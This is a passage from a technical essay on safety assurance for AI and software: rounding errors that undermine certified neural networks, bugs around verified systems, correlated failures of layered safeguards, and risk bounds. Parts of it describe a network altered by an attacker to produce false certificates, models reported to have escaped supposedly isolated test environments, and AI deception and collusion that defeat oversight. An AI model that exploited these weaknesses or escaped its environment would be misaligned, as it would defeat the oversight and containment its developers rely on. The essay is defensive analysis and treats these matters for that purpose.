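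Even if they are right, the difficulty is in finding the exact extremes. Classical error analysis gives a looser bound that is easy to compute. When a machine adds n numbers in any order, the rounding error is at most about (n − 1) · u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for the 32-bit format. For the sum 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216, the error is at most about 6, so the result must lie between about −4 and 8, a range that includes both 2 and 0. Such a bound is useful if the network's numbers are small enough to keep the error well below the safety margin.

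### Allowing for rounding

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to the Lipschitz certificates described earlier. These certificates often underestimate how much change a network can tolerate, so it was unclear whether rounding could make them false. Murray tested an existing, formally verified certifier that calculates with exact fractions, so the only rounding is in the network.

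For three ordinarily trained image networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. A search found none at the sizes of change that researchers normally study. Murray then altered the digit network as an attacker might, by adding 1,000,000 to every value in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but the search proved 24 of those certificates false. After similar alterations, the search found 204 false certificates for a network that classifies clothing and 370 for one that classifies small photographs. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

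Rounding may therefore be a minor concern at 32-bit precision for a developer who trained the network, but it is a serious concern for a buyer who relies on a certificate when accepting a network from an untrusted supplier.

Murray's repair adds an allowance for rounding to the test. It certifies an image only if

m > L · ε + E.

Here m is the winning class's lead over a rival, L limits how fast that lead can change as the image changes, and ε is the largest permitted change to the image. E bounds the effect of rounding on the lead, for the original image and for every permitted altered version. If m is 0.7 and L · ε is 0.6, the image passes when E is 0.05 and fails when E is 0.2. The new test rejected every certificate that the searches had shown to be false, and it certified nothing for the altered networks at the normal sizes of change.

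The allowance also rules out some true certificates. Murray recovered some of these by running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic and replacing some worst-case estimates with measurements. The table gives the share of test cases that each method certified.

| Task | Rounding ignored | Worst-case allowance | Allowance with measurements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
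| Clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Small colour photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| Particle physics data | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |

In 16-bit arithmetic, which developers often use to run large models, the method certified nothing.

Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified program of about 2,000 lines of Python, which AI tools wrote under Murray's direction. Murray confirmed that the part of the program without the rounding allowance gives the same results as the verified certifier on three networks. The theory assumes that the machine rounds after every operation in the standard way, so it does not cover processors that fuse several operations into one. Murray ran the networks one operation at a time on an ordinary processor, but the same network on a GPU may need a different allowance.

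Murray describes DeepPoly and DeepZ as sound for floating-point execution, although both failed two of the tests by Szász and colleagues. Both findings can be right if the guarantee holds only for a particular precision and order of operations. The guarantee can also limit how many inputs a tool verifies. On four of Murray's five image networks, a 32-bit GPU version of DeepPoly verified at most 0.02% of test images as both correctly classified and robust.

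Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its number format. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a common replacement for sigmoid functions that take more computation. SoftSign never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic, so a proof of monotonicity based on the exact function would not apply to the program. However, according to Murray, the networks in the paper's benchmark have at most 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers solved few of the tasks.

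A developer can also avoid floating-point numbers by using a quantized network, as Jia and Rinard suggest. Quantized networks can calculate with whole numbers, so the order in which numbers are added doesn't affect the result as long as no number grows too large for its format. Quantizing changes the weights, so the proof has to be about the quantized network.

A reviewer should first ask for the number format, library, processor and batch size, then run stored inputs in that configuration and at higher precision. This comparison takes little computation. It would expose Murray's altered networks, whose rounding errors are about a million times larger than normal. It would also expose the switches of Szász and colleagues, which ruin almost every answer, if it is run in an environment that triggers them. It would probably miss Jia and Rinard's specially built images. A proven rounding allowance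 covers those images too, for the kind of execution it models and if the certifier has no bugs.

The comparison has to tolerate small differences between machines. *TAO* (2025) describes how to set a tolerance for each operation in a network, using theoretical rounding bounds and measured thresholds. The method can show that a machine ran the stated network to within normal rounding, and can trace a dispute to a single operation. The measured thresholds are not worst-case bounds, so passing this check does not prove that the final output is safe.

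### Bugs around verified software

A verified program usually depends on unverified code to read files, receive messages and start the verifier. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found across IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs.

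| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool accepted programs after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A Chapar client tested the wrong variable, so its check always passed |
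| Verified protocols | 0 | None found in more than eight months of searching |

All 11 bugs in the connecting code were in Verdi and Chapar, and nine of them made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code.

One of Verdi's crashes happened in code generated from a verified function. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory while listing the missing requests. The proof established which list the function returns but did not cover how much memory it needs.

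The bug in IronFleet's build tool could invalidate the proofs of every component checked with it. The software package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. The verifier printed its normal closing line and then a message about the crash, but the build tool stopped reading after the closing line. It therefore accepted every program, including one that asserted a falsehood.

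For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555 reports. They warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users. Still, the team looked specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none, which is good evidence for the proofs.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) had found a similar pattern in compilers. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, they generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. If two compilers give different results for a valid program, at least one is wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested crashed and also silently produced wrong code.

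One of the compilers was CompCert, much of which had been proved correct. Six of the wrong-code bugs were in its unverified front end, which processes the program before the verified stages. In one case, a program tested whether −1 is at most a number that is always 0 or 1, and the compiled version evaluated the test as false. Two more bugs came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor, which allowed CompCert to generate instructions containing numbers too large to fit. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected those instructions.

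CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to more of the compiler, partly in response to these reports. Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time to test the development version of early 2011 and found no case where it produced wrong code. In every other compiler they tested, they had found bugs in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. But their random programs contained no floating-point numbers, so these tests provide little evidence about how CompCert would compile a neural network.

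In both studies, the proofs appear to have removed the kinds of faults they addressed, and the remaining faults were at the edges of what had been proved. This is encouraging for reviewers because those edges can be small. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the interface components typically had only a few hundred lines of code. But they did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier, so their study is not evidence that those are reliable.

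A tester can check an interface by dropping, duplicating and reordering messages, interrupting disk writes and returning false error codes. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit around such tests, and it detected 10 of the 11 bugs in the connecting code and 13 of the 16 overall. It would probably find a smaller share in a new system, because the team designed it after studying these bugs. It missed the memory failure, which needs a separate test under heavy load.

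A reviewer can test the tools by submitting a false claim to check that they reject it, then stopping the prover partway through to check that they report a failure. These tests take minutes and would have exposed the build tool's bug. Passing them removes most of the doubt about whether the prover runs at all, but little of the doubt about subtle errors in its reasoning, such as those behind some of the incorrect verdicts at VNN-COMP.

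A useful way to check a compiler is to compile the same program with a second, unrelated compiler and compare the outputs of the two compiled programs. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, so agreement removes much of the doubt about the compiler for the inputs tested. It provides no evidence against a mistake in the source program.

### A specification that omits the harm

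The other specification bug that Fonseca and colleagues found was in IronFleet. A client that receives no reply from a server usually sends its request again, so the server may receive the same request twice. If the request is to add 5 to a balance, the server should add 5 once. IronFleet's program did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection against repeated requests by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.

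IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. They meant the specification to make several servers behave like one, and in their view this does not include removing duplicate requests, which the application can do itself. Someone who doesn't know this could still build an application that relies on a protection nobody has proved.

Suppose a second team verifies the altered server with a different tool on a different machine. This reduces the doubt about the first tool, but it doesn't rule out the duplicate payment, because the altered server satisfies the specification and a correct verifier has to accept it. More proofs against the same specification wouldn't rule it out either. An estimate of the remaining risk therefore has to count the doubt about the specification once for the whole group of proofs. A later section works through this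 calculation.

One of two checks that Fonseca and colleagues suggest is to break the system on purpose and run the verifier again. If the system still passes with a safety function disabled, the specification does not require that function. The team automated this check by making random changes to IronFleet's code. Reproducing the gap in the specification took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts for three functions. The method works only for protections that the developers have already built, since it has to disable them.

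The second check is to prove consequences of the specification and see whether they make sense. The team combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value. Anyone who expected one operation to add 1 would see that the specification was missing something. The team recommends having people who did not write the specification do this check.

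These checks can remove most of the doubt about a requirement that a reviewer thinks to test, but very little of the doubt about harms that nobody has considered. For those harms, the developer needs evidence about actual outcomes, such as a daily comparison of account balances with the payments that customers intended.

### False assumptions about the environment

A proof can also use the right specification but describe the system's surroundings incorrectly. Chapar's proof assumed that the network delivers messages reliably, but its servers used UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate them. One lost message could prevent a server's clients from ever seeing an update. Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds if the stated communication properties hold, which is correct but did not help users of that version.

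In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that models under evaluation had gained access to outside organisations' systems from test environments that the companies had assumed were isolated. OpenAI described this in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and Anthropic in a July disclosure.

If several safety arguments assume that a model is isolated, one open route out of its environment can invalidate them all. A reviewer should have someone test the isolation from inside, for example by trying to contact an outside server, look up an internet address or reach a neighbouring test machine. Each failed attempt is evidence that one route is closed in the current configuration, but it is little evidence about routes the tester did not try. The test should be repeated whenever the network settings change.

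The developer can also rely less on isolation. If the test environment contains no real passwords or payment accounts, an agent that escapes will have none to use, however it got out. It may still attack outside systems by other means, so the developer also needs a monitor outside the agent's control that records its connections and can cut them off.

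## Estimating how often layers fail together

Two safety layers can fail on the same input even if they share no compiler, verifier or specification, because some inputs are hard for almost any method. To know how much a second layer adds, a developer has to estimate how often both layers fail at once.

### When to multiply failure rates

Suppose layer A fails on 5% of inputs and so does layer B. The rate at which both fail is

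P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails).

Suppose layers A and B each fail on 5% of inputs. If they fail independently, B fails on 5% of the inputs that A misses, so both fail on 0.25% of all inputs. If B instead fails on half of the inputs that A misses, both fail on 2.5%.

If the layers' failures aren't independent, the joint failure rate could be anything from 0 to 5%. A cautious developer who knows nothing else should assume 5%, which treats the second layer as adding no protection.

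A developer who wants to claim more can collect inputs that A misses and run B on them. If A misses 500 of 10,000 representative inputs and B misses 250 of those 500, the estimated joint failure rate is 2.5%. If B instead catches all of 200 inputs that A missed, the developer can say with 95% confidence that B misses fewer than 1.5% of such inputs. With A's failure rate at 5%, the joint rate is then below 0.075%, which is lower than independence would predict. The 200 inputs have to be a random sample of A's failures, because well-known failures may be unusually easy for B to catch.

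This method becomes impractical for very reliable layers. If two layers each fail once in 100,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion uses. Checking that figure takes about as many trials as measuring the joint rate directly. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak.

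### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system follows the majority. Some engineers hoped that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They used the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

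The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

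Programs from different universities also failed together. One such pair failed on 325 of the same inputs, when about two would be expected if the programs failed independently. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute these errors to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

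The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the students had followed no proper development process, and that a later experiment with six programs had found hardly any identical faults.

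Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been published. They also pointed out that the six-program study had not tested independence. Counting identical faults cannot replace such a test, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Their strongest evidence is that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, with one of the critics on its team, also rejected independence. A stricter development process might still remove many shared faults, but Knight and Leveson knew of no controlled experiment that showed this.

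Voting helped considerably even though the failures were correlated. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a majority of three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, a majority of three would have failed on about 1. Knight and Leveson therefore warned against relying on N-version programming where lives depend on extremely low failure rates, but they did not reject it altogether.

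### Difficult inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separately written programs should be expected to fail together. Their explanation starts from the difficulty of an input x, written θ(x). This is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on x. If two versions come from developers who had no contact, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

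P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. The second step follows from the definition of variance. The term (E[θ])² is the answer under independence, so the variance is exactly the amount that multiplication leaves out. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and each of two layers fails on a hard input with probability 0.5 and never fails on the others. Each layer then fails on 5% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, both layers would fail together on 0.05², or 0.25%, of them. If they are independent only once we know whether an input is hard, both layers fail on 25% of hard inputs, which is 2.5% of all inputs. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the variance in failure probability across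 inputs. The joint rate is higher because the first layer fails only on hard inputs, so its failure raises the second layer's chance of failing from 5% to 50%.

The gap widens with more layers of the same kind, because each one halves the joint rate instead of dividing it by 20.

| Layers | Joint failure rate under independence | True joint failure rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.5% |
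| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.25% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.31% |

A developer can use the same idea to improve an estimate by sorting the inputs into groups of similar difficulty and measuring each layer's failure rate in every group. The developer then multiplies the layers' failure rates within each group and averages the results, weighted by how common each group is. In the example this gives the correct 2.5%. If a group still mixes easy and hard inputs, the estimate will usually be too low.

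Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, point out that such models describe an average pair of versions, but a developer has one specific pair. In the example, two particular layers might miss the same hard inputs, giving a joint failure rate of 5%, or miss opposite halves of them, giving a rate of 0. The model gives a good reason to expect correlation, but the developer still has to measure it for the layers actually used.

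### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that come from different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). An input then has two difficulties, θ_A(x) for method A and θ_B(x) for method B, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods, and negative if inputs that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

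Suppose again that each method finds 10% of inputs hard and misses half of those, but that the methods may find different inputs hard.

| Inputs that are hard for both methods | Joint failure rate | Compared with independence |
|---:|---:|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | Ten times worse |
| 4% | 1% | Four times worse |
| 1% | 0.25% | The same |
| 0% | 0% | Better |

In this example, mixing methods is never worse than using one method twice. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* likewise describes Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case, even when the covariance is not negative. But using one method twice can be better when the other method misses far more inputs. If method A misses one input in 1,000 and method B misses one in five, two A layers may well fail together less often than one A layer and one B layer.

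### Seven alignment techniques compared

For AI alignment techniques, nobody has failure data comparable to Knight and Leveson's. Dung and Mai therefore reasoned from the literature about when each technique might fail. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions, and judged for every combination whether the condition gives the technique a non-negligible chance of failing. The conditions are:

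- **Cost:** the technique makes systems so expensive or so much weaker that developers don't use it.
- **Capability:** AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together to undermine oversight.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas.
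- **Evaluation:** judging work is about as hard as doing it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour in new situations.

The table gives the judgements from their summary table.

| Technique | Method | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People rate outputs, and training favours those with high ratings | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
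| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI system rates outputs by written principles | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation; cost unclear |
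| Representation engineering | Developers find and change internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides tasks among AI systems, and training passes the combined skill back to them | Cost, generalisation |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical entries, and RLHF differs from them only in being safe from collusion. These three techniques also place the smallest burden on developers. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is risky, because a single condition could make all three fail.

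Debate and representation engineering share far fewer failure conditions. Both may fail through bad generalisation, but under each of the other conditions at least one of them should still work. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them. Nobody had shown that debate works in training a highly capable general system, so it was unclear whether the two could be combined. Bad generalisation is also the most common weakness, and only Scientist AI is free of it.

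The table's entries are less certain than they appear. Debate gets credit for resisting deception because of formal results about idealised debates, which may not apply to real ones. The paper's text also contradicts the table in places. Iterated amplification may suffer from deception and collusion according to the text, but not according to the table. For Scientist AI, growing capability is listed as a weakness in the text but marked as unclear in the table.

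Even a perfect table of this kind would not give a joint failure rate, because it contains no estimate of how likely each condition is or how often a technique fails when the condition occurs. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception might fail with different models. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which often form the outer layers of a real system. The table is most useful for deciding which combinations to test first.

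### Language models that check each other

When one language model checks another, researchers can directly measure how correlated their errors are. Raw agreement is a poor measure because two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 80% of questions even if they never make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues corrected for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and found that more capable models make more similar errors. As models' mistakes become harder for people to detect, developers may rely more on AI oversight while it becomes less independent.

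Eckhardt and Lee's explanation accounts for little of this trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend in models trained to follow instructions but had only preliminary evidence about causes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that pick at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher for accurate models and for models that share a developer or a base architecture. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because one wrong answer can be closer to the truth than the others, and better models can be more likely to choose it.

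Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, drawn from five systems, 23 models and three languages, and 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about 115. Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

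Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The task was to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that encloses them. Using a different programming language does not prevent this mistake.

Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence for the method. However, much of the benefit came from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

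*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the share fell to 24%. Changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference. Failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. This is a problem for safety layers, which matter most in unusual situations.

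Using a different type of AI judge may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another kind of AI system for grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Shared training could be the cause, but both kinds of judge may also have read the criteria too literally. The human graders who supplied the "correct" answers also sometimes disagreed.

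*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a measure of how independent a model is from another model whose work it checks. The measure is the checker's miss rate on the other model's errors divided by its miss rate on errors from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates shared blind spots.

Suppose one model writes code with a security flaw in 5% of programs, and a second model that checks the code misses 10% of flaws that testers planted. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that 0.5% of programs contain an undetected flaw. If the second model misses 40% of the flaws that the first one actually writes, the true figure is 2%. Ghanem's ratio is then 4, so a developer who tested the second model only on planted flaws would underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

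### Inputs from an attacker

These rates are averages over some distribution of inputs, and an attacker can change the distribution. In the earlier example, both layers fail on 2.5% of ordinary inputs, but an attacker who sends only hard inputs gets past both 25% of the time. If the layers always treat the same input the same way, an attacker who has found one joint failure can reuse it and succeed every time.

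A very low average rate of joint failure may therefore offer little protection. If two layers both failed on only one in a million of the 10⁹⁴ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt, 10⁸⁸ additions would still get past both. Even an attacker who tried a million additions at random would have a 63% chance of finding one that worked.

Against an attacker, the risk depends on whether any input makes all the layers fail and how much effort it takes to find one. If two methods have no hard inputs in common, the combination remains safe whichever input the attacker chooses. A proof gives the same protection within its scope, if its assumptions hold. Ghanem warns that attacks on one model often work on similar models, so layers built from related models may offer little protection against a determined attacker.

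For a layer without a proof, the developer can report how long skilled testers searched for a joint failure, what access they had and what they found. The developer can report the same information if the AI system itself might look for ways around its safeguards, because tests in which the system does not try to evade the safeguards provide little evidence about how they perform when it does.

### Pairs with a reason to fail differently

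Before relying on two layers, a developer should be able to explain why whatever defeats one would not defeat the other. The table gives four examples.

| Pair | Why their failures may differ | What could still defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about an infusion pump's network, and random tests of the assembled pump | The proof covers rare inputs that tests miss, and tests can reveal faults in parts the proof leaves out | A dose limit that is too high |
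| Learned detector for harmful requests, and a fixed limit on payments | Misleading wording can fool the detector but doesn't change the amount | Many small payments, if the limit applies to each one separately |
| Language model and human reviewer | They learn in different ways and may notice different things | Information that neither receives |
| Language models from two companies | Their training methods differ | Training data that both companies use |

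The first pair has the clearest reason to fail differently. If the network gives a wrong dose for one reading in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing the error, but a sound verifier will not certify the network for that reading. A proof about the network doesn't cover a motor that delivers twice the requested dose, but the first test reveals that fault. The proof may also have no faults within its scope, and the next section includes that possibility in its calculation.

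*Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies models of diversity to combinations of fault-finding methods like these. A developer can look for the same effect by planting known faults. Suppose the developer plants 100 faults in copies of the pump, 50 that affect only rare inputs and 50 that affect the hardware or its connections.

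| Type of fault | Planted | Found by proof | Found by tests | Most that both could miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rare inputs | 50 | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| Hardware and connections | 50 | 5 | 47 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 53 | 51 | 5 |

The proof misses 47 faults and the tests miss 49, but at most 5 faults can escape both, because each method finds nearly all the faults of one type. Multiplying the miss rates would give about 23. The covariance is negative, as in Littlewood and Miller's best case. But the result depends on which faults the team chose. If most real faults were mistakes in the dose limit, both methods could miss nearly all of them.

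Ghanem recommends fixed analysis tools and proofs over learned checkers where available, because they don't share a language model's training. Their coverage is limited, however. A tool that detects memory errors, for example, does not detect that a program lets the wrong person approve a refund. Ghanem also warns that a human reviewer who sees the model's verdict first may adopt its mistakes. The reviewer should therefore record a judgement before seeing the verdict.

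Evidence about a pair of layers also goes out of date. If a developer replaces the model behind one layer, the new model may share more errors with the other layer even if it makes fewer errors overall. Suppose the old model failed on 5% of inputs and the other layer also failed on a tenth of those, while the new model fails on 3% and the other layer also fails on half of those. The share of inputs on which both layers fail rises from 0.5% to 1.5%.

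## Adding tests and calculating the remaining risk

A test result normally applies only to the input tried, but a proof about the program can extend it to untested inputs. Tests can also show how often the system fails in cases that no proof covers. To get one risk figure for the whole system, a developer can combine that failure rate with the chance that the proofs rest on a mistake.

### The smart sensor case study

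*Combining Testing and Proof to Gain High Assurance in Software* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra, 2013) analyses a commercial alarm unit that its authors were assessing for use in nuclear power plants. The unit converts a sensor's signal into a measured value, such as a temperature or pressure, and raises an alarm if the value passes a limit. The alarm may switch on a warning light or shut down a whole process. The unit's software is about 12,000 lines of C. The team wanted to show that, in one configuration, the measured value is never wrong by more than 1% of the range.

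They set out to prove that the conversion is monotonic, so that a higher input never gives a lower output. Suppose the range is 0 to 200 degrees, and the software gives the correct reading for two inputs that should read 50 and 52 degrees. For any input between those two, both the software's reading and the correct reading must lie between 50 and 52 degrees, so they can differ by at most 2 degrees, which is 1% of the range.

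To cover the whole range, the tester chooses the inputs that should give readings of 0, 2, 4, ..., 200 degrees. Limiting the error to a fraction r of the range takes 1 + 1/r tests, or 101 for 1%. If the tester spaces the inputs evenly instead, the number of tests depends on the conversion's steepest slope, and rises to 201 if that slope is twice the average.

The proof was harder than the tests. Frama-C, the tool the team used, checks what a function does in one run, but monotonicity is a relation between two runs, so the team wrote extra functions that run the code on two inputs and compare the outputs. Frama-C could not combine the results into a proof about the whole conversion, so the team did part of the work by hand.

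| Part of the software | How the team showed that it is monotonic |
|---|---|
| Reading the input | Formal proof |
| Converting signals to a common format (over 1,000 lines) | Partly formal proof and partly by hand, for one type of device |
| Trimming and scaling | Formal proof, apart from some basic mathematical facts |
| Linearisation | By hand |
| Joining the parts | By hand |

One of the unproved facts was that multiplying both sides of an inequality by a nonnegative number preserves the inequality. This is of little concern, because rounding does not reverse the order of two ordinary numbers. The proofs done by hand leave more doubt, since no tool checked them.

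The analysis took 15 days and the tests took one. Bishop and colleagues estimate that doing the analysis entirely by hand would have taken two days but given less confidence. Because the tests were automated, running the 1,001 tests needed to reduce the error to 0.1% would have taken about the same time.

The team concluded that the software meets the 1% limit and that the alarm works whenever the input exceeds its threshold by more than 1% of the range. The second conclusion depends on the alarm logic responding correctly to the converted value. The team mentions a formal proof of such logic as a possible extension but does not report one. The result applies only to the configuration they analysed.

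The method works best with few inputs. For an error of 1%, a function of two inputs generally needs about 40,000 tests, although 101 are enough if the function averages its inputs. A developer could use the method for a small monotone network, but not for a language model, because it has far too many inputs and its answers have no comparable order.

### A bound on the total risk

Most systems have a remainder that no proof covers and that tests can only sample. Let u be the share of use that falls in the remainder, p the failure rate there, and d the probability that an assumption shared by all the proofs is false. The probability of failure on a randomly chosen use is then at most

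u · p + d.

If the shared assumptions are true, the proofs rule out failures within their scope, so the system can fail only in the remainder. It fails there on a share u · p of all uses. If a shared assumption is false, the bound allows for the worst case, in which every use fails. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) derives a bound of the same form for a two-layer system.

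Suppose an AI agent decides on refunds. Customers send 90% of requests through a form with fixed options, and the developer has proved that the agent follows the company's written refund rules for every possible combination of options. The other 10% of requests are free text. The developer tests the agent on 3,000 random free-text requests and finds no failures.

If the agent failed on 0.1% of free-text requests, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. Free-text requests make up a tenth of use, so they add at most 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

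Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the written rules are wrong, for example because they allow refunds the company never meant to give. This adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk, a hundred times as much as the remainder. The table shows what the developer gains from different improvements.

| Change | From the remainder | From doubt about the rules | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.01% | 1% | 1.01% |
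| 30,000 failure-free tests instead of 3,000 | 0.001% | 1% | 1.001% |
| Proofs that cover 99% of use | 0.001% | 1% | 1.001% |
| Doubt about the rules reduced to 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.11% |

More tests or proofs barely change the total until the developer reduces the doubt about the rules.

The two parts of the total also describe different kinds of risk. Over a million requests, a failure rate of 0.01% means about 100 wrong decisions. The 1% doubt is about whether the rules are right. They probably are, in which case they cause no wrong decisions, but there is a 1% chance of a mistake that could affect all million requests. The difference matters because a company might be able to afford 100 wrong refunds but not a million.

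A doubt that affects only one proof needs less weight. If there is a 1% chance that one verifier has a serious bug, and half of all uses depend on that verifier alone, the possible bug adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the remaining risk.

### What the bound assumes

The developer has to measure coverage as a share of actual requests, not of possible inputs. The estimate can be fairly rough in this example, because even if free text makes up 20% of requests instead of 10%, the remainder still contributes only 0.02%.

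The 3,000 tests have to be a random sample of the free-text requests that customers will send. Requests that the developer's staff invent may be clearer and politer than real ones. Even a sample of last year's requests may be unrepresentative after the company launches a new product. The calculation also assumes that customers do not try to deceive the agent.

Testers also need a reliable oracle, a person or procedure that decides whether each answer is right. If the oracle relies on the written rules, it will accept every refund that those rules wrongly allow, so the tests will not reduce doubt about whether the rules are correct.

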